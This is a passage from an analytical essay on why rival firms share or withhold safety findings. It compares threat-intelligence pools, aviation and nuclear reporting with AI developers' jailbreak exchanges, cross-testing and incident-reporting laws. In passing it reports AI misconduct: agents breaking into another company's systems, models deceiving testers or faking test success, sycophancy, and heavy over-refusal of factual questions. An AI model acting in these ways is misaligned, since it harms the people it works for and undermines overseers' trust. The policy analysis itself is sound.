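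The Cyber Threat Alliance applies the same principle more strictly. Four competing security companies, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, founded it in 2014, and it became an independent non-profit in 2017. At first, each member had to contribute a minimum number of new virus samples every day that were not already on VirusTotal. The Alliance later moved to a points system that gives more credit for information about how an attack works and who is behind it. Members that fall below the minimum can lose access to what the others contribute.

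Awarding points for context makes it harder for members to meet the quota with variations on a familiar attack, though a member could still withhold its most valuable discovery. The Alliance has lasted, which suggests that its members consider R larger than E. But virus samples are numerous and quickly go out of date, so each one gives its holder only a small edge.

### Engineers at rival steel mills

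Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987) describes a much less formal exchange among American mini-mills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. In interviews, people at all but one of the companies studied said their engineers regularly traded know-how with other companies, including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another mill who had probably solved it. Some companies even trained competitors' workers for free.

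There was no contract and no mediator. Engineers remembered who had helped them, and stopped helping people who gave nothing useful in return.

Von Hippel uses a simple model to explain when this pays. Suppose two firms each have one piece of know-how. It is worth r to any firm that uses it, and an extra Δr to its owner as long as the rival lacks it. If the firms keep their secrets, each has r + Δr. If they trade, each has 2r. Trading is therefore better for both when

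r > Δr

A firm benefits from sharing only if what it receives (R) is worth more than the competitive advantage it gives up (E). This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the engineers' repeated dealings with each other help to solve it.

We can test this condition in the earlier market with two quantity-setting firms. There, one finding that cut costs by 3 had an own-use value of 21 and an edge of 23, so the condition suggests that the firms shouldn't trade. For the test, each firm has a different finding of that size, and the savings add up.

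| What the firms do | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their findings | 121 | 121 |
| Firm 1 gives, firm 2 keeps | 100 | 169 |
| Both give | 144 | 144 |

Trading findings raises each firm's profit by 23. The edge of 23 existed only when firm 2 had no finding of its own. When both firms have secret findings, neither has lower costs than the other, and most of that edge is gone before they trade. An AI developer will likewise overestimate E if it values its secrets as if its rivals had none.

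The study did not measure profits, so it can't confirm that the mills gained what the model predicts. Later evidence suggests that people weigh R against E before they share information. Stephan Schrader surveyed managers in the American steel industry for *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1991). They were more willing to pass on information when the other firm was not a direct competitor and when that firm could have obtained the information elsewhere.

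### Near misses in the air

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's because the industry had no routine way to pass it on. United had no obvious commercial reason to withhold it.

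The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, the American space agency, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details, issues alerts about urgent hazards and puts reports in a public database.

If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

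Airlines also pool data from their safety programmes and aircraft recorders. Since 2007, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has combined these data in a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. Its members operate nearly all American airline flights. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings, for example, with the industry average, but can't see the rate of a named competitor. The FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data to punish contributors.

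Protecting the people who report seems to be essential. In 2008, a reporting programme for pilots at American Airlines lapsed after the company and the pilots' union could not agree on how to protect those who reported. The FAA's promise to pilots had not changed, but they also feared discipline from their employer.

Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their competitors, so E is small in aviation, though not zero. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) studied share prices after crashes and found signs that some passengers switched to competitors on the same routes, while others seemed to avoid flying altogether. Airlines that shared few routes with the one that crashed were therefore mostly harmed. Competitors on the same routes could gain from the crash, yet they also contribute data.

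A joint team of government and industry experts estimated that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while these schemes were growing. But airlines also installed better systems for warning pilots about terrain and other aircraft, trained crews in better simulators and bought more reliable aircraft. Shared data helped the experts decide which of these measures to put first. Nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened without that data. The number of reports to NASA doesn't measure safety, because it rises when people become more willing to report.

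Pooled data can also go unused. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport. Nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on those records.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

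In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misunderstood what was happening reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse elsewhere. The warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who had a reactor from the same company. In March 1979 they made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

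Later that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American operator belongs to it. INPO analyses incidents at each plant and tells the others what to change. Its inspectors, who include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with the rest.

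This is the clearest case of shared harm avoided (H). Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have led the public to demand that all of them close. Part of H is also a legal liability. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every American operator must help pay, up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. By the break-even rule, advice that cut the chance of owing that much by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $1.6 million to the company, even if nobody blamed it for the accident.

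E was close to zero when INPO began because most operators were regulated monopolies, each selling electricity in its own area. A safer plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Pennsylvania. Competition increased from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Operators kept sharing information through INPO after this change. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that safety got worse at the reactors that were sold, and some measures improved.

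INPO also protects its members from public exposure. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold INPO's incident reports from the public, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. The public can therefore do little to check how well the system works.

Members can't easily ignore what they learn. The mutual company that insures the plants requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO can also take its concerns to a manager's superiors. In 1987, the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

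A typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980, but by 2000 the median was zero. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably contributed to this drop, as did the regulator's new rules after Three Mile Island and owners' financial incentive to keep reactors running. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

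### How closely these industries resemble AI

| Case | Who receives what | Contributions | Main terms | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing feeds | Each company kept its own | Little between take-down companies | E, with a small R for the better-informed company | Contracts that forbade sharing |
| ISACs | Benefits depend on the fee | Often thin, and one centre closed | R, X and E | Members may have had little to report |
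| VirusTotal | Results go only to companies that add a scanner | At least one newer company joined later | R | Publicity for the new scanner |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | Access requires a minimum contribution | Regular, because the rules demand it | R against E | Samples lose value quickly anyway |
| Steel mini-mills | Engineers help those who help them | Common at all but one company | R against E | Friendships between engineers |
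| Aviation | Anonymous reports and industry averages | More than two million reports to NASA | X, then H | Better aircraft, equipment and training |
| Nuclear power | All operators receive lessons and private grades | Every American operator takes part | H | Stricter regulation and the profit from reliable plants |

Aviation and nuclear power have the most impressive records, but sharing is easier in those industries than in AI, partly because their technology changes slowly. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a lesson about one of its valves stays useful to everyone who owns a similar model. R is smaller for AI models that last only months, although the edge also disappears sooner.

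Both industries also have strong regulators. The FAA can offer pilots protection in return for a report because it could otherwise suspend their licences. The same offer would be worth little to an AI developer that faced no penalty for the incident and no duty to report it. Nuclear operators knew that the government could impose stricter rules if INPO failed.

The products also differ in how much safety affects customers' choices. Passengers choose flights by price and schedule, and electricity from a safe reactor is the same as electricity from a dangerous one, but a business choosing an AI agent may well ask how often it obeys hidden instructions. For findings of that kind, a developer is more like the take-down companies, which competed on how much they knew and kept it to themselves. Those companies were selling the information itself, though, while a developer sells a model. Knowledge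 of an attack is only one of many things that make a model attractive, so a developer should lose a smaller part of its business by sharing it.

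## What do AI developers share with one another, and what do they keep?

The largest AI developers compete for the same customers, but since 2025 they have shared with one another attacks that work on their models, and two of them have tested each other's products. No law required this, so what they shared and what they kept is some evidence of which findings they think would lose value if shared. Most of the record comes from the companies themselves.

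### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined them the next year. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share safety information. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive what the others send. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

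- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into the text a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate the models, and how.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons of mass harm, attack computer networks or act autonomously.

Company experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what the agreement would cover and what legal protection the members needed. Meanwhile, the Forum practised on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. A company gives up nothing by sending rivals what it has already published, so these briefings tested the process for passing on information but not whether companies would use it to share unpublished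 findings.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. They had also used it to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests about subjects such as biology that could come from a researcher or an attacker. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies outside its membership.

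A jailbreak repository is a collection of working attacks whose value depends on secrecy (S). The members still share these repositories with competitors in confidence.

The Forum has not published how many items members exchanged, who contributed them, or whether the recipients already knew about them, so one company could have supplied nearly everything. The agreement also has no announced minimum contribution like the Cyber Threat Alliance's. The Forum says the information supported its members' efforts to make their models safer, but doesn't name a model that changed as a result.

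The Forum describes the exchange as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety. This is roughly where we would expect rivals to share, based on the sharer's sum. Few customers choose a model because it refuses to help build a weapon, so E is small. A disaster involving one company's model could bring new rules for all of them, so H is large. The description does not include everyday failures that customers notice, such as a coding model that fakes a successful test.

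But lawyers worried about competition law might have limited the agreement in the same way, because competitors can more easily justify exchanging information about weapons than about product quality. The agreement's scope is therefore consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

Incidents and near misses also have no category of their own. A member could report the weakness behind an accident as a vulnerability without telling the other members about the accident, and so avoid some of the harm from exposure (X). The Forum says it wants its exchange to work alongside incident-reporting schemes as they appear.

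### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The mutual tests of 2025 produced a much fuller record. In June and early July, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models through the API, the interface that outside programmers use to build products. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its own models because they would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it couldn't use tests that depend on that reasoning. The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the chance of a serious misunderstanding.

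Anthropic relied heavily on a Claude-based agent that played the user and invented unusual situations. Anthropic based its scores for helping with misuse on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns each. OpenAI's tests included 13 scenarios designed to elicit behavior such as breaking a promise or claiming to have finished an impossible task. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times.

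| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Better results | o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best public models, or better | Claude was good at obeying its standing instructions when a user tried to override them |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |
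| Problems on both sides | Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree | Both companies' models misbehaved at similar rates in the staged scenarios |

These results are not a fair ranking, and both companies warned against reading them as one. OpenAI had designed nearly all its staged scenarios to expose faults in its own smaller models. Anthropic gave OpenAI's models tool-use instructions in a format it had developed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tools in about 6% of conversations, and Bowman and colleagues think the format almost certainly caused them.

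Anthropic said it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and learned how to improve its tests from testing OpenAI's models. OpenAI's parallel report mostly describes findings that confirmed what it already knew. The problems Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, and the strong performance of OpenAI's reasoning models matched its internal results. The newer findings came from subjects OpenAI didn't usually test, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

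In their summaries, neither company names a serious flaw that only the other's tests had caught. The return from sharing (R) therefore seems to have been modest, mostly better tests and some reassurance.

The companies also risked little. Their models were already on sale, so a rival could have run many of these tests without permission, though with the filters on. Criticism of a model also does less commercial damage once its successor is out, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared on 27 August. OpenAI could say that the new model had improved on several of the weaknesses.

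Earlier that month, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* links this to an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic was evidently more comfortable with a rival looking for faults in Claude than using it to build a competing product.

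Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and the testers often don't know the other company's models well. They thought publishing test materials could reach more people for less effort. Two companies may therefore stop exchanging findings because their researchers have better uses for the time, a reason unrelated to any of the five terms.

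### The contract for further tests

On 21 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with their lawyers earlier that year on a legally binding contract to formalize their testing of each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercially available models to look for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers, and neither would have kept the other's data.

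There is no good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the deal to test each other's AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as still under way, as does Mint. But the original headline, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, puts the negotiations in the past. The Korean broadcaster SBS, in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, adds that a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

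The proposed terms are informative even if the contract came to nothing. A contract limited to commercial models would not have covered the July attack, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. But a rival with access to unreleased models would learn how capable they are and perhaps when they will go on sale. In the quantity-setting model from the 1980s literature, a rival can profit from such news. Elon Musk proposed on 15 September that competing developers review each other's models before release. Such reviews would catch more problems, but the developers would also lose more in E.

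The promise not to keep data probably protects both the answers and the tests. Without it, a company could store the answers it received and use them to train its own models, or store the questions sent to its models and have a copy of its rival's tests.

### Sharing against a common opponent

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google object when others distill their models without permission. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect such attempts, particularly by Chinese companies. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, and the others declined to comment (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times).

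The companies have a commercial motive. American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous source in the report. The companies also cite a safety concern, that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had extracted Claude's abilities through unauthorised distillation.

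A developer can benefit from helping a competitor detect someone who is copying AI models. Suppose developer A knows how to recognise the copier's accounts, and the copier has a 40% chance of getting past developer B's defences. A cheap copy of B's model would take sales worth 50 from A as well. If A shares what it knows and the copier's chance falls to 10%, A's expected loss in sales falls from 20 to 5. A gives up almost no competitive advantage, because customers don't choose a developer for its ability to resist copying.

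The exchange suggests that fierce competitors can agree on what to send and trust one another to keep it confidential. American banks shared information in a similar way to defend against floods of hostile traffic. But it is harder to draw conclusions about findings where the developers have no common opponent. In both cases, competitors gained little when one company failed to defend itself, whereas a developer that keeps a fix for unreliable agents to itself may win customers from rivals whose agents still fail.

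Prompt injection falls between these cases because developers face a common opponent but also compete on their defences. Whether they share their best defences would therefore be a better test of their willingness to share than whether they share tips about copiers. The Forum's update isn't detailed enough to show whether they do.

Although the companies had a common opponent and a lot of money at stake, they limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. A lack of sharing between rivals is therefore weak evidence that they are protecting a competitive advantage.

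### Reports from outside researchers

Developers also receive flaw reports from outsiders. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for submitting such reports. Anthropic and Google each ran one, and OpenAI ran two. The rest belonged to bodies such as CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and one at the Forum.

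They found "little evidence" that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors, even when other models plausibly have the same flaw. Three of the developers' four systems had some provision for sharing or coordination, so the forms themselves don't seem to be the main obstacle. Someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models usually has to report it to each company, on forms that require different information. OpenAI's form for security flaws has 7 fields, while MITRE's has 53.

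The finding is limited because a study of forms and policies would not detect a developer that checked a report and then passed it to the Forum's members in confidence. Some of the jailbreaks in the members' repositories may have come from outsiders. Small developers would still not receive such reports, because they don't belong to the Forum.

If developers do keep outsiders' flaw reports to themselves, weighing what they would gain and lose by sharing does not explain it well. An outsider who has found a flaw can tell a rival tomorrow, or post it on social media, as many do. Keeping the report private therefore gives the developer only a short advantage, much like Hirshleifer's foreknowledge. Longpre and colleagues point to competitive incentives, but they did not measure motives. A developer might also keep a report to itself because the terms on which it received the report don't clearly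 allow it to pass on the details, or because nobody on its staff is responsible for working out who else is affected.

Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that lets the person who found a flaw send one report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. That person then decides whom to tell, instead of the first developer. An independent researcher sells no competing model, so E is zero for them. The study presents the tool and early user feedback, but has no figures yet on whether more reports reach the companies that need them.

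### What developers hide from their evaluators

Negotiations with outside evaluators show more directly what developers want to protect. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express in October 2026, described talks about letting evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies feared that the evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

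Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already worked with would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

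Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic would give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic's staff could tell them almost anything except users' data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic could ask METR to black out information in a few categories agreed in advance, but could not stop it from publishing.

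Users' data is protected for privacy reasons, and the legal exclusion probably has something to do with X. The architecture is competitively sensitive because it would help a rival build a better model, whether or not that model was safer, but it is hardly a safety finding. This suggests that developers often guard safety information because it reveals how their models work. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that safety information and competitively sensitive information can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an explanation of why a model learned to deceive its testers might be hard to separate from details of how its developer trained it.

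### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed common rules for reporting incidents. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) that the companies had been in contact about safety for several weeks, and compared their work to cooperation between airlines.

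Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says they modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

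The body would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing of models before release, spell out how developers should keep their voluntary safety promises, and certify auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan by 李, adds that the working group had not decided who could join or whether the body would run tests itself. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations.

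In late September, the Authority was still a plan without a chief executive or defined enforcement powers, and it appears not to have opened since. It is also unclear who would receive the incident reports. A developer would lose little E if only the Authority's staff saw them, but if fellow members did too, its closest rivals would learn where its models fail. In either case, the plan would fill a gap in the Forum's agreement.

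### How the record compares with the sharer's sum

Some of this conduct matches what the economic models predict. Developers share most readily when a rival's weakness would hurt them too, as with weapons and copied models. They share with companies that can share something in return. Tsoy and Konstantinov's model predicts that large firms will trade mainly with others of similar size, and the Forum's six members and the OpenAI–Anthropic tests fit that prediction. Developers withhold information that could help a rival learn about a coming product or how to build one. When an attack would be dangerous to publish, they prefer to share it confidentially.

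The record is less consistent with S. Public release should destroy the most secrecy-dependent value, yet Anthropic has been releasing test materials for anyone to use, including the auditing agent it used on OpenAI's models. This may be partly because an agent that invents new situations doesn't lose its usefulness the way a fixed list of questions does. Anthropic may also gain when other researchers adopt and improve its methods, which would count as R.

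X doesn't explain everything either. Several developers told the public about their models' break-ins in 2026, although confidential reports to a few rivals would have exposed them to much less criticism. In some cases, outsiders already knew or were about to find out. The sum also leaves out any obligation developers may have felt to the organisations their models had attacked.

Outsiders see only what developers share, so it is hard for them to judge how much developers keep. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 safety findings in a year. Keeping them from rivals is worth 1 unit each for 900 of the findings and 50 units each for the other 100. If the developer shares the 900 and keeps the 100, it can truthfully say that it shares 90% of its findings, but it has given up only about 15% of their competitive value (900 of 5,900 units). Outsiders would see the same 900 findings from a second developer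 that made no others and shared them all.

Seeing more exchanges would not show how many jailbreaks developers kept private. Someone would need to see both the shared and the private ones. METR's six employees might come close to that at Anthropic, but their planned reports are about risks, incidents and safety practices, not about what Anthropic chose to tell its rivals.

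## Which rules and arrangements would make disclosure worth the sharer's while?

Outsiders cannot see how many findings AI developers withhold, but the right rules could make withholding them less attractive. A rule helps only if it changes a gain or loss that matters for the particular finding. In the invented figures for the misdirected browser agent, publishing left the developer 5 worse off. Full protection from lawsuits and bad publicity would remove X (2), reducing the loss to 3. If the developer also published the cause of the flaw but not the attack, it would keep S (3) and break even.

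| What holds the developer back | Remedy | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| E | Give access only to contributors | Members send worthless findings, or shut out smaller rivals |
| E | Let members delay | Rivals' customers stay exposed in the meantime |
| E | Pay for findings | Buyers can't judge a finding before they see it |
| S | Control access to tests | Someone leaks a test or trains a model on it |
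| S | Share causes instead of test items | The explanation reveals how the developer trains its models |
| X | Remove names from reports | There are so few developers that readers can guess |
| X | Keep reports confidential and limit their use in court | Careless developers escape the consequences |
| Weak R | Check contributions and set a minimum | Members meet the quota with trivial findings |

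### Protecting the edge

Contribution rules like those of VirusTotal and the Cyber Threat Alliance work best when exclusion would hurt a firm that doesn't share. In the earlier market with six firms, each firm had a different finding. A firm that used the other five findings and withheld its own earned 81, compared with 47 if it shared. If the other five firms shut it out, their costs would fall so far below its own that it couldn't sell at a profit, and it would earn nothing.

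A pool can also let members delay sharing a finding. Suppose a developer finds a flaw that a rival would discover by itself in six months. For each month that the rival has the fix early, the developer loses customers worth 8 and gains 3 from the lower risk of shared harm. Telling the rival immediately means a net loss of 30 over the six months. If access to the pool is worth 20 to the developer, it won't join on those terms, but it will join if members may wait three months, because the net loss falls to 15.

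The rival's customers remain exposed for those three months, and the rival may replace the model before the fix arrives. A pool could forbid delay for flaws that might injure people. H is usually large for such flaws, so members would have less reason to object.

Payment could compensate a developer for the competitive advantage it loses by sharing, but a price is hard to agree on because buyers can't judge the information until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay for it (Arrow's paradox). A trusted tester could solve part of this problem by running the seller's attack on a copy of the buyer's model and telling the buyer only how often it worked. However, a developer that expects to be paid has a reason to hold findings back until someone buys them. Charging members of a sharing group for one another's losses, as Gordon and colleagues proposed, would require estimates of incident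 costs that nobody has.

### Keeping tests usable

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members use what they receive to build benchmarks and to generate training data that closes known safety gaps. A member that contributes its test prompts should therefore expect rivals to train on material derived from them. The Forum could prohibit this, but it would struggle to check what is in a member's training data.

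A developer could instead give its test to a neutral body that runs it on everyone's models and returns only the results. Rivals then learn that they have a problem without seeing the questions. But they can't check the questions for mistakes, so they may blame a bad result on the test.

Sharing the cause of a failure doesn't spoil the test, but it can increase E if the explanation reveals how the developer trains its models. The explanation could also be wrong, and a rival may need weeks of experiments to check it, whereas it can try a working attack within minutes of receiving one.

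### Reducing the cost of exposure

An anonymous report to NASA could come from any of many thousands of pilots, but one to the Forum could come from only six companies, and a detail such as the month in which the developer retrained its browser agent might identify which one. An organiser could wait for several similar reports and combine them, but this would delay urgent warnings.

Confidentiality matters more when developers can't predict what a court will do. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm chatbots do. OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face.

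Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using a safety report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from server logs and witnesses. This would reduce the legal risk of writing a report while preserving victims' claims. It would not remove the risk entirely, because a plaintiff who has read the report knows which logs to ask for.

Immunity from the claim itself would go much further, but it could remove a developer's reason to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $5 million and prevents accidents for which it would otherwise pay an average of $8 million in damages. The developer takes the precaution because it costs less than the damages. If reporting each accident cancelled the damages, the developer would save $5 million by skipping the precaution and reporting the accidents. The FAA limits this danger by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations from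 its promise to pilots.

### Getting something useful back

A quota for contributing findings to a shared pool works only if the pool checks their quality well enough. Suppose access to the pool is worth 40 units to a developer. By contributing a valuable finding, it would lose 23 units of competitive advantage, for a net gain of 17. Writing up a trivial variation on a known attack would take effort worth 1 unit. If the pool excludes members it catches submitting trivial findings, the developer does better by submitting a trivial one unless the pool catches at least 55% of them.

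Reviewers can test whether an attack works and compare it with those they already have, but they can't do this with a report of a near miss inside another company. A pool could give more credit for findings that improve the recipients' models, but the recipients would then have to reveal how vulnerable they were.

Quotas can also reduce R for everyone by filling the pool with trivial reports. The Forum warns that vague mandates can burden members with "low-value noise", meaning information without context or clear relevance.

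### When the law requires a report

A developer that discloses an incident may lose customers to rivals that are hiding similar ones. In the earlier example, customers paid 94 to a developer that stayed silent and 40 to one that disclosed a serious incident. If the law required all developers to publish their incidents, those with incidents would get 40 and those without would get 100. A developer with an incident would still lose customers, but no longer to rivals that had hidden similar incidents.

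The duty can discourage a developer from looking for incidents if it applies only to those the developer knows about. Suppose a search of old activity logs costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of uncovering an incident. If fixing the underlying problem is worth $10 million to the developer, the search is worth a net $1 million on average. But if the developer must report what it finds, and reporting costs it $8 million, the search loses $1.4 million on average, so the developer is better off not searching.

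Lawmakers could punish developers for incidents they should have found. In this example, suppose the fine is $20 million and an outsider has a one in four chance of discovering an incident that the developer missed. Not searching then costs the developer $1.5 million on average, which is just enough to make searching worthwhile. Reducing the $8 million cost of reporting would also get the developer to search, and would not depend on outsiders finding anything.

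American prosecutors have also given companies a reason to look for problems. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice issued a memo on corporate use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo cites the September White House accord, under which companies should have controls that let them detect problems quickly and fix them. A developer that had avoided looking for problems would presumably find it harder to defend itself.

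### The duties that exist now

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Act's voluntary code of practice adds detailed deadlines for companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

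| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Largely the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
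| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
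| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Largely the same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

These triggers would miss many useful incidents. When the OpenAI model uploaded a file in order to cite it, nobody was hurt, and none of the triggers would have applied. In California, even a break-in at another company counts only if it causes catastrophic harm, injures someone after a loss of control, or involves the kind of deception described in the table.

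The penalties may also be too small to change a developer's mind. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a failure that nobody else would discover, disclosure cost the developer $20 million, so the fine would hardly matter. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Forum warns that short deadlines can lead to premature and unreliable reports if authorities expect a full explanation immediately. Anthropic's hurried search in July, which missed a fourth break-in, supports this concern. The EU's code addresses it with a brief first report, followed by updates and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Forum also argues for narrow definitions of what developers must report. Its members have an interest in narrow definitions because they would have to file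 the reports, but the Forum is right that too many minor reports could hide the serious ones.

### A report to a regulator does not reach rivals

None of these laws requires the regulator to warn other developers. A developer that reports confidentially therefore loses almost nothing in E or S, but it also gains little R or H. Reporting also exposes it somewhat to the regulator, while a rival with the same flaw remains unaware of it.

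Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the reports, with the details combined and the names removed. By then, many of the affected models will have been replaced. The state can also pass reports to other parts of government, but that doesn't give competitors a fix.

Rivals might share less with each other if telling the Forum about an incident triggered a duty to report it. The Forum therefore recommends keeping mandatory reporting separate from voluntary exchange, and using voluntary exchange for near misses. A regulator could also promptly send out anonymized lessons from the reports it receives, as NASA does.

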